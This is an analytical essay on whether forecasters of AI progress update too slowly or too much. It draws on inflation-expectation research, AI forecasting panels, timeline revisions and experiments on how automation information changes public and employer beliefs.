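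A group's average forecast can underreact to news even when its members overreact. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues ran a similar test on individual professional forecasters in 2020 and found that they overreacted for most of the economic series studied. Suppose each forecaster gets a separate, noisy hint about inflation and should move a quarter of the way towards it, but moves halfway. If inflation turns out four points higher than expected, the noise cancels out and the average hint is four points, so the consensus rises by two, which is too little. But a forecaster whose own hint was eight points goes up by four when only two were justified. The average of a large panel forecasting AI progress could therefore underreact while many of its members overreact.

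### Why a date can drift

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If they say 60% today but are sure they will say 70% next month, they should say 70% now. This rule still allows many small moves in one direction, as long as a few large moves in the other direction balance them.

Median dates don't follow this rule. Suppose AGI has a constant arrival rate of 10% a year, so that the chance it hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−0.1t). That chance falls to one half when t is ln 2 ÷ 0.1, or about 6.9 years, so in January 2026 the median date is late 2032. If AGI has not arrived by January 2027 and nobody has learned anything else, the median is still 6.9 years away, in late 2033. The median date predictably slips by a year for every year without AGI.

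In the same example, the probability of AGI by a fixed deadline stays the same on average. In January 2026 the chance that AGI arrives by January 2036 is 63%. A year later it has probably fallen to 59%, because a year has passed without AGI. There was also a 9.5% chance that AGI would arrive during that year, which would raise the probability to 100%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 63%. With median dates, we see only the cases where AGI hasn't arrived, because nobody forecasts the date of something that has already happened.

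A slipping date alone doesn't prove that a forecaster who always puts advanced AI twenty years away has made a mistake. A median of twenty years corresponds to an arrival rate of about 3.5% a year, and someone who gave that forecast in 1966, 1986, 2006 and 2026 has not contradicted themselves. However, their 1966 forecast implied only a one in eight chance of going sixty years without AGI, while a forecast of a hundred years implied about two in three. The sixty years without AGI therefore favour the slower forecast by about five to one, so it is fair to criticise the first forecaster for never lowering the rate.

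A sensible forecaster's predicted date for AGI may move later by more than a year for each year that passes. Suppose they think AGI's arrival rate is equally likely to be 10% or 2% a year. Their median forecast is then 14 years away. After ten years without AGI, they should give the slower rate a 69% chance, and their median forecast is now 20 years away.

People can watch AI systems improve, whereas the reasoning so far assumes that AGI arrives without warning. A forecaster who sees the expected milestones met on schedule should expect the remaining time to shrink as the years pass. Recent forecasts have shortened faster than that. Metaculus's median for AGI fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about 7 years away in early 2026.

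If a forecaster's median date stays the same for a year, the forecaster has probably had some good news about AI progress, because without any news the date would usually have moved later. The Coibion-Gorodnichenko test suits forecasts of a quantity at a fixed time, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2026, much better than it suits median dates.

### Nine months of a panel's revisions

LEAP has asked one such question twice, in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026. Panellists gave probabilities for how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'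 from 7.50 to 7.89. The average among members of the public barely rose, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Most participants changed their forecasts only slightly. 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level. So people who made large revisions were almost as likely to become less impressed by AI as more impressed. The level people thought most likely changed more clearly. The share of experts whose top choice was level 8, a "technology of the century", grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 the first time and level 8 the second time.

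Superforecasters started lower on the scale and moved about twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between them from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The experts may have taken in the evidence earlier, with the superforecasters catching up, or the superforecasters may have seen the experts' first answers and given them some weight. One revision isn't enough to tell. If both averages rose by a similar amount every time LEAP repeated the question, slow updating would become the more likely explanation, because the next rise would then be predictable.

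When LEAP opened its survey on METR's time horizon on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Three days before the survey closed, the Mythos preview raised it to just over three hours. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

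The median expert forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the historical doubling time at around 210 days, or seven months, but the doubling time during 2025 at only about 135 days. Those figures are for the 50% horizon, so the comparison is rough, but the median expert seems to have used the old growth rate after a year or more of faster growth. At the 2025 rate, the forecast would have been about five and a half hours.

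The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Perhaps the experts expected progress to slow sharply, or few of them checked that their shorter and longer forecasts were consistent.

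### Were forecasters right or too slow?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored 421 people's forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The forecasts came from a survey run by the website AI Digest. The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks related to AI research.

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
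| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 matches human experts | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

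The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24% by the time some people answered. The revenue forecast was the furthest off. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure was also out of date, since it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

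A second scoring was much harsher. In October 2026, Todd reviewed about 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own forecasts, made as a member of LEAP. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did. AI scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

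The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had thought that AI might do well on hard problems with known answers but still struggle to have original ideas.

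The two scorings partly agree, because both found that people underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. The scorings disagree on the benchmarks, and the most obvious difference between them is who answered. The AI Digest found its respondents through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. LEAP's superforecasters and members of the public are a much broader group.

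But boldness alone doesn't explain the better forecasts, because within the AI Digest survey, people who expected such machines after 2030 did about as well as people who expected them sooner. A more likely explanation is that people who read an AI newsletter know the benchmarks and how quickly scores tend to rise once models start to make progress on them. The Cybench forecasts fit this, since some of the people who guessed too low argued from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend.

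The two scorings also cover different periods. Epoch AI's respondents forecast a year ahead, to the end of 2025, while Todd's comparison runs well into 2026 and so includes more of the recent speed-up. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the old one. He also misread benchmark scores. When scores are low, progress tends to multiply them, so going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

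The timing of Todd's scoring also makes forecasters as a whole look more prone to underestimating AI progress than they may turn out to be. In October 2026 he was checking several forecasts for the end of December. AI could already have beaten a forecast that was too low, but nobody could know yet if a forecast was too high. Todd mentions one forecast that might prove too high, his own of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies. On FrontierMath, though, the forecasts would have been far too low whatever happened in the last two months.

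A more basic objection is that benchmarks may be the wrong measure for scoring forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares popular forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in real research work. He argues that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the METR trend or the scenario *AI 2027* would suggest, and that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. Todd agrees that most people were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. But revenue is also a real-world measure, and it grew faster than almost everyone expected. Customers were finding AI useful enough to pay for, even if it failed at long and messy projects.

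### A forecast that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, publishes its revisions with reasons. Its main milestone has been the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project moved its forecast dates later during 2025, mainly because it changed its view of how AI progress works, more than its view of how good the latest systems were. In its new model of progress, published at the end of that year, AI speeds up AI research less than in the previous model during the years before it can fully automate coding.

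Evidence from AI systems in 2025 also made the shortest timelines less likely. Greenblatt, who forecasts AI separately from the project, had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. It didn't, although he thought progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate. Progress that beats the historical trend can still lead forecasters to lengthen their timelines if they had taken seriously the chance of something much faster.

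In 2026 the project moved its dates earlier again. The table gives the median dates that two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model with smaller research speed-ups before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; impressive new coding models |
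| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four main reasons for the April change. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measure, the project had added results from new models, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. The fourth reason was a judgement by Kokotajlo. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The new dates undid only part of the earlier delay because, as a commenter on the update pointed out, they fell between the project's original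 dates and those from the end of 2025.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had grown less happy with time horizons, because they couldn't say what length of task would show that AI had automated coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred to work from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the amount above 1 is AI's contribution, and their simple model assumes that this contribution doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 then, that AI's contribution would double every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. AI's contribution would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

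The forecast date depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. If the doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5, the date moves to November 2027. If today's uplift is 4, the average Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, it moves to September 2027. But a METR study of developers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, since programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. The project found this somewhat reassuring, and it is, though the same people chose the inputs for all three.

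### One report and a large revision

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They examined internal test results and records of computing use, and interviewed about 15 staff.

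The main measure was an index that combines benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If they were right, the company might be expected to progress more than twice as fast. So either they overestimated the help they got, or something other than their own work, such as computing power for experiments, was holding research back. METR, however, saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months.

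Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR said its estimate might be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, since there were signs that growth had picked up further in recent months.

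Outsiders can't judge most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's team disagreed somewhat about what the evidence meant, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had a reason to want investors to think its research was accelerating. This calls for caution, but METR does not take payment for its evaluations, and its researchers saw the data that readers can't.

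Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the boldest of the authors, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expected it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed development.

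They started from METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled and its guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August the authors had thought events were moving only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

The result varies a lot across the range around METR's estimate. If progress is 1.3 times its old rate, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of about 1.2, and if progress is 3 times as fast, it gives 2.4. The authors wrote quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

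In 2025, the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. METR's report suggested that AI was already helping a great deal, so it was reasonable for the report to affect the project's forecast more than another high benchmark score would have.

A large revision could be justified even for a forecaster who trusted the report less because of the missing evidence. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster had given a 30% chance to AI already speeding up research a lot, and thought METR was four times as likely to publish such a report if this was true as if it was false. The forecaster should then raise the probability to 63%. If the missing evidence made them think the report was only twice as likely, they should raise it to 46%.

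However, forecasters should count only what is new. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. In July Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's figures to estimate that AI was making the company's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, and the estimate measured researchers' output, which can grow faster than AI capabilities. According to Zvi, a commentator on AI, Anthropic had also published its own estimate, six weeks before METR's report, that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. A forecaster who had already taken these figures seriously had less to learn in November.

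In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought that many of the people revising their forecasts were making updates they should have made months earlier, but worried that some were going too far. Zvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Both criticisms could be right because they are about different people. If several well-known forecasters shorten their timelines in the same fortnight after reading the same report, their revisions are not separate pieces of evidence.

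Forecasters can guard against both faults by saying in advance what would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* did this earlier in 2026. Its author thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff as productive as if they all worked four times as fast, but promised to shorten his timelines radically if he came to believe it. Readers can compare a later revision with such a promise, whereas almost any revision can sound sensible when the forecaster explains it afterwards.

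### Why the test can't settle it yet

On short-run measures, the broad panels' record looks most like slow updating. LEAP's experts seem to have used an old growth rate for time horizons, and most of the misses Todd found are in the same direction. But a group whose forecasts are usually too low has a positive c in the Coibion-Gorodnichenko equation, which is not the same as a positive β. Estimating β requires at least two successive forecasts of each target from the same group, to test whether larger upward revisions came before larger errors. LEAP has begun to repeat its questions, but the repeated question about AI's effect on society is about 2040, so the errors in those forecasts can't be measured yet.

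Even with repeated forecasts, slow updating and sensible caution look the same within a single episode. Someone who thought in early 2025 that the faster trend was equally likely to last or fade was right to forecast something in between. That forecast proved too low because the trend lasted, but if the trend had faded, it would have been too high and people would have blamed hype. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had decades of quarterly data, in which some inflation news lasted and some didn't. AI forecasters have had one major acceleration since 2024, and it pushed up mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue together, so a dozen misses may provide little more evidence than one.

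The AI Futures Project's record looks more like reasonable updating than overreaction or slow updating. The project moved its forecasts in both directions and gave reasons for each change that others could dispute. It moved them earlier three times in 2026, which could be a sign of slow updating, but new data came before each move. The November revision is the most likely to be an overreaction, because it was large and relied mainly on one uncertain estimate. If later evidence on research speed at Anthropic or other companies leads the project to reverse most of that revision, an overreaction will seem more likely.

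A forecast's error can't be measured until the milestone arrives or its deadline passes. In August, Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave it a 90% chance by October 2070.

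## How forecasts reach the public and employers, and what they change

Few people read panel surveys or METR's reports. Most hear about AI forecasts from the news, colleagues or an employer, if they hear about them at all, and many form a view by using a chatbot. Even when experts revise a forecast promptly, the revision may take a long time to reach the people whose plans depend on it, and some who hear it won't believe it. Economists have measured both problems for inflation forecasts.

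### How an inflation forecast spreads

Carroll (2001), in *The Epidemiology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, borrowed a model from the study of disease. In most epidemics people infect each other, so an illness spreads slowly while few people have it. But when hotel guests caught Legionnaires' disease from a contaminated air-conditioning system, every healthy guest ran the same risk, however many others were ill. Carroll treats inflation news like the air conditioning. Newspapers print the view of professional forecasters, and every household has the same chance of reading it in a given quarter. Households that read the forecast adopt it and the others keep their old one, as in the earlier model of inattentive forecasters. The average household expectation is then:

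M = sN + (1 − s)M₋₁

Here M is the inflation rate that households on average expect over the next year, M₋₁ is that average one quarter earlier, N is the forecast in the news, and s is the share of households that adopt that forecast each quarter.

The equation needs an assumption about what households expect when they haven't read a forecast lately, because the coming year is no longer quite the year their last forecast covered. Carroll assumes people believe that inflation has an underlying rate whose changes nobody can predict, so someone who read a forecast of 3% last spring still expects 3%. That belief was sensible, since American inflation after 1959 behaved roughly this way.

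For household expectations (M), Carroll used the University of Michigan's household survey, and for professional forecasts (N), a survey of professional forecasters, both from 1981 to 2000. Carroll estimated that the share of households picking up a new forecast each quarter (s) was 0.27. Suppose everyone expects 4% inflation, and the professionals then cut their forecast to 2% and leave it there. The household average falls to 3.5% after one quarter, 3.1% after two, 2.8% after three and 2.6% after four. About 72% of the gap closes in a year, and a household picks up a new forecast every 11 months on average.

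Carroll also checked whether views flow from professionals to households. Professionals' forecasts helped to predict inflation even after accounting for households' forecasts, but households' forecasts added nothing to the professionals'. Household expectations caught up faster when newspapers wrote more about inflation.

Carroll's equation fit the data slightly better when he added a constant. The new estimates implied that if professionals kept forecasting 3% inflation, households' expectations would settle at about 3.7%. They would also adjust much faster than without the constant, with over 90% of the movement done in two quarters. So households may have been slow to hear the experts, or they may have heard quickly and still expected more inflation.

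### What differs when the forecast is about AI

Carroll's model assumes that the news reports a single forecast. That is a reasonable simplification for inflation, because journalists interview much the same forecasters about the same index. But a reader of AI news in November 2026 could find a median date of 2050 for AGI in one article and a forecast that AI would replace the best human researchers in 2027 in another. The two forecasts concern different milestones and come from different people, but a headline may mention neither fact. If experts don't share a view, reading more such articles won't bring the public closer to an expert consensus.

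An old AI forecast can also be further out of date than an old inflation forecast. Inflation forecasts go up and down, so a household that last read one a year ago may still be about right. But if the AI forecast in the news rises by the same amount, g, every quarter, the public's average forecast eventually trails it by g(1 − s)/s. With Carroll's estimate of s, that is 2.7 quarters' worth of movement, so the public would stay about eight months behind even though everyone reads the news sooner or later.

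The LEAP panel allows a rough check of whether AI forecasts spread at Carroll's rate. In summer 2025, the public's average answer about AI's effect on society by 2040 was 0.68 levels below the experts'. At Carroll's rate, the public should have closed about 61% of that gap over the next nine months, a rise of 0.4 levels, even if the experts' average hadn't changed. The public's average rose by only 0.07 levels. Assuming the experts' average stayed the same, this means only about 3.6% of people adopted the experts' view each quarter, roughly an eighth of Carroll's estimate.

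One comparison isn't enough to settle the question. The public may have heard what experts think and disagreed, much like the households that kept expecting more inflation than the professionals did.

### What people learn from using AI

In May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, according to Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026). Even among adults without a job, about half used one weekly. Most Americans therefore have some evidence about AI from their own use rather than from journalists, just as shoppers see prices for themselves.

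But a shopper who remembers last month's prices has seen inflation. A chatbot user sees how good AI is today, and learns how fast it is improving only by remembering how an earlier version handled a similar task. Someone who uses an old or free model may not even see what the best current AI can do. This may be one reason the American public and Anthropic's staff agreed about current AI but not about AI in 2030.

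Adding personal experience to Carroll's equation shows how it could keep the public and the experts apart:

M = sN + uE + (1 − s − u)M₋₁

Suppose that each quarter a share s of the public revises its view to match the forecast in the news, N, and a share u revises its view to match what its own use of AI suggests, E. If N and E stay the same, the public's average settles at (sN + uE)/(s + u). For example, if the news reports an 80% chance that AI will be able to do some task by 2030, people's own use suggests 40%, and s and u are equal, the average settles at 60%, even if people keep reading articles that report 80%. A much better product could raise E, and therefore the average, without anyone reading a forecast.

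It is hard to measure how using AI changes people's expectations of it, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to use it. Anthropic matched the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users with records of what they did with Claude, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*. Those who delegated more work to Claude expected AI to take on more of their work in the coming year. Because Anthropic had records of use, misremembering can't explain this link, but people chose how much to delegate, so their expectations may have led them to delegate more.

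Even heavy users don't seem to rely only on their own experience to judge how fast AI is improving. People in occupations where AI can do a lot and people in occupations where it can do little expected similar improvement over the next 12 months. If they had judged only from their own work, their answers would probably have differed. They may have relied on the news, or on a general impression that each model is better than the last.

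Using AI seems to teach people less about its effect on jobs than about its capabilities. The Claude users who delegated most were also more optimistic about their own pay and job security. But in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the users whose work AI had sped up the most were more worried about AI displacing workers. The two results may be compatible, since people can feel secure in their own jobs and still fear for others. Respondents in the smaller survey worried more about junior colleagues' jobs than about their own. Someone who finds that a report now takes an hour instead of a day has learned about AI's capabilities, but still has to guess whether their employer will want more reports or fewer people.

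### How an information experiment works

Researchers can get around the problem of who chooses to use AI, or to read about it, by giving information to people at random. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2019), in *Monetary Policy Communications and their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, did this with nearly 20,000 Americans whose purchases the market research company Nielsen was already tracking. The experiment went as follows:

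1. The researchers asked everyone how likely they thought various inflation rates were over the next year. This gave each person's starting belief.
2. They randomly divided people into groups. Eight groups received different pieces of information, and a control group received none.
3. They asked everyone for an inflation forecast again straight away, and returned three and six months later.
4. They compared what the groups bought over the following months.

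Because participants receive the information at random, the groups are alike on average in income, politics and interest in economics. If one group then expects lower inflation than the control group, the information caused the difference. A control group also matters because people often give a different answer when asked twice, especially when the questions are worded differently, as they were in this study.

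A simple way to describe how much people trust the information is the weight w they give it:

new belief = w × information + (1 − w) × old belief

Someone who expected 6% inflation, read that the Federal Reserve's target was 2%, and now expects 3% has moved three-quarters of the way to the target, so they gave the information a weight of 0.75. For a whole group, researchers look at how much people's starting beliefs still matter afterwards. At a weight of 0.75, two people who began four points apart end up one point apart. Coibion and Gorodnichenko report that people who received the latest inflation rate, the official forecast or the target ended up with very similar expectations whatever they had expected before, so they clearly had not ignored the information.

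On average, these simple numbers lowered expected inflation by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points. The Federal Reserve's full statement after a meeting, which is long and technical, had about the same effect. A *USA Today* article about the same meeting had only half the effect, although it was much easier to read.

Coibion and colleagues think people discounted the article because it came from a newspaper. Respondents rated newspapers as less credible than friends, government sources or social media. People with less education or income discounted the article the most, but this was not true of the official statement. A second newspaper article had a similar effect to the first. The articles didn't contain exactly the same information as the statement, so the experiment can't completely separate the effect of the source from that of the content. A better test would attribute the same text to different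 sources.

The effect also wore off. After three months the groups had moved more than halfway back towards the control group, and after six months there was no difference left. This does not fit the simplest version of Carroll's model, in which a household keeps the last forecast it read until it reads another. One widely reported AI forecast might therefore change people's expectations for only a few months, unless later news repeats it.

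The experiment also suggests another reading of Carroll's 0.27. The average would move just as much if 54% of households saw the forecast each quarter and moved halfway towards it as if 27% saw it and adopted it completely. More coverage would help if households completely adopt the forecasts they see, but a more trusted source might help more if they move only halfway.

### Telling the public when AI will arrive

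In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment on AI timelines with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060. A control group saw no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

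Reading any of the three texts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment from technology, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Earlier dates didn't generally worry them more than later ones, and none of the texts changed support for the policies. People's estimates of when jobs would disappear also hardly changed, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

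Strangely, when the groups were tested separately, only the one given the most distant date, 2060, became significantly more worried. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim that AI would replace teachers within two years. This is plausible and would fit the inflation experiment, in which people gave less weight to a source they didn't trust. But a statistically significant result in one group and not in another doesn't mean that the two groups differ significantly, so the 2060 result may be partly luck.

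The experiment is better evidence about persuasion than about policy views. The texts barely shifted people's estimates of when job losses would come, so the results reveal little about whether expecting early losses changes which policies people want. Someone who reads "2030" and doesn't believe it has no new reason to want a basic income. Worry did rise a little without any change in policy views, but the rise was too small to be a good test of whether worry affects them.

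The groups were also fairly small. If they were equal in size, each had about 610 people, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of three or four percentage points in support for a policy. The result rules out a dramatic effect of timelines on public opinion in early 2024. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, when far more people have used AI and 2030 is only a few years away.

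### Telling employers what machines can do

Employers use expectations about AI more directly than most survey respondents do. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, ran an experiment on German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They emailed more than 80,000 addresses from the profession's official register and ended with a sample of 1,736 tax firms, typically with nine employees. The sample was only about 2% of the addresses, but the respondents resembled the profession in age, gender and region.

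The advisers first estimated the share of core tasks that a machine could already do in each of four occupations. Three groups then saw an animated chart comparing their answers with estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute's figures were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. One group saw the figures for clerks and assistants, another those for advisers and auditors, and the third all four. The control group saw only its own answers.

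Nearly all the advisers had given lower figures than the institute. This means little for tax clerks, since nobody could guess higher than 100%, but 89% of the advisers also guessed below the institute's figure for auditors. Those who saw all four figures raised their estimates by an average of 13 percentage points for clerks, 12 for assistants, and 9 each for advisers and auditors. Those who saw figures for only two of the occupations also changed their estimates for the other two, so they seem to have drawn a general conclusion about automation in their trade.

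Brüll and colleagues then estimated how a change in beliefs of that size affected what firms expected and planned.

| Expectation or plan | Control group's average | Effect of the change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 percentage points |
| Profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 percentage points |
| Wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 percentage points |
| Cost growth | 1.7% | No clear effect |
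| Hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | No clear effect |
| Dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | No clear effect |
| Firms planning further training | 76% | About +5 percentage points |

The advisers expected to earn more but pass little of the increase on in wages. They expected the largest gain in revenue per hour, 7.3 percentage points, from tax clerks, whose work the institute rated as completely automatable. Yet they did not plan to employ fewer clerks.

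Staffing plans are hard to measure in firms this small. One person is 11% of a nine-person firm, so a modest effect could be hidden by large differences between firms. But the researchers also matched the firms to online job advertisements and found no change in vacancies, which makes it less likely that they missed a large effect.

The results on revenue and profit need more caution. The advisers answered those questions soon after seeing a chart suggesting they had underestimated automation, so some may have given optimistic answers because the chart seemed to imply them. The effects might also disappear with time, as the inflation experiment's effects had after six months.

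The information described what existing technology could do, and much of it concerned bookkeeping and payroll software that predates chatbots. The experiment therefore shows how employers respond to learning about the present, not to a forecast. Learning that AI will be able to do a clerk's work in 2030 might have less effect on this year's training budget and more on whether to take on an apprentice.

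### Why a belief may change one plan and leave another alone

Tax advisers had good reasons to keep their clerks. In 2023 Germany had more than three vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so a firm that dismissed a clerk could struggle to find another. A national fee schedule fixes the price of many services, and German law reserves some filings for licensed advisers. A firm whose clerks work faster can therefore serve more clients at the same price, and has less reason to fear losing clients to a rival or to software. Some advisers also said that clients want to talk to a person, and firms traditionally sort the box of receipts that a client brings in at the end of the year.

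In a trade where firms compete for clients and workers are easy to find, the same belief might lead to dismissals. If demand for translations is limited and agencies compete on price, an agency that learns that AI can do half the work may plan for fewer translators. So the German result doesn't show that expectations about AI generally have no effect on hiring.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same news. Candia, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2020) show that a central bank's attempt to make people spend sooner by raising their inflation expectations can backfire. Households that think inflation is bad for the economy expect to be poorer, so they may spend less. An accountant who reads a forecast that AI could do most of their work might likewise study accounting software, leave the profession or dismiss the forecast. These responses could offset one another, so an average change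 of zero would not show that the forecast had no effect.

A change of belief is also more likely to affect a decision that someone is about to make anyway. The tax advisers already ran firms with training budgets, and three-quarters of the control group were planning more training. Menon and Zhang's respondents, by contrast, gave opinions on national policies that they couldn't introduce, and many probably already had settled views on government spending.

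Other experiments suggest that information about automation can change policy views and career plans. Brüll and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Philipp Lergetporer and co-authors in which workers became more willing to train after learning how automatable their own occupations were. The increase was around five percentage points in the most automatable occupations. In a 2022 study by Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh, information about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain. The findings on training are not fully consistent. Participants may have responded partly because they were told what machines could do, which is harder to dismiss than a predicted date.

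There is less evidence about young people choosing what to study. Another study that Brüll and colleagues cite found that disadvantaged German teenagers who received a mentor came to want jobs with a lower risk of automation. But a mentor does much more than pass on a fact about automation, so the teenagers may have changed their plans for other reasons, such as generally higher ambitions.

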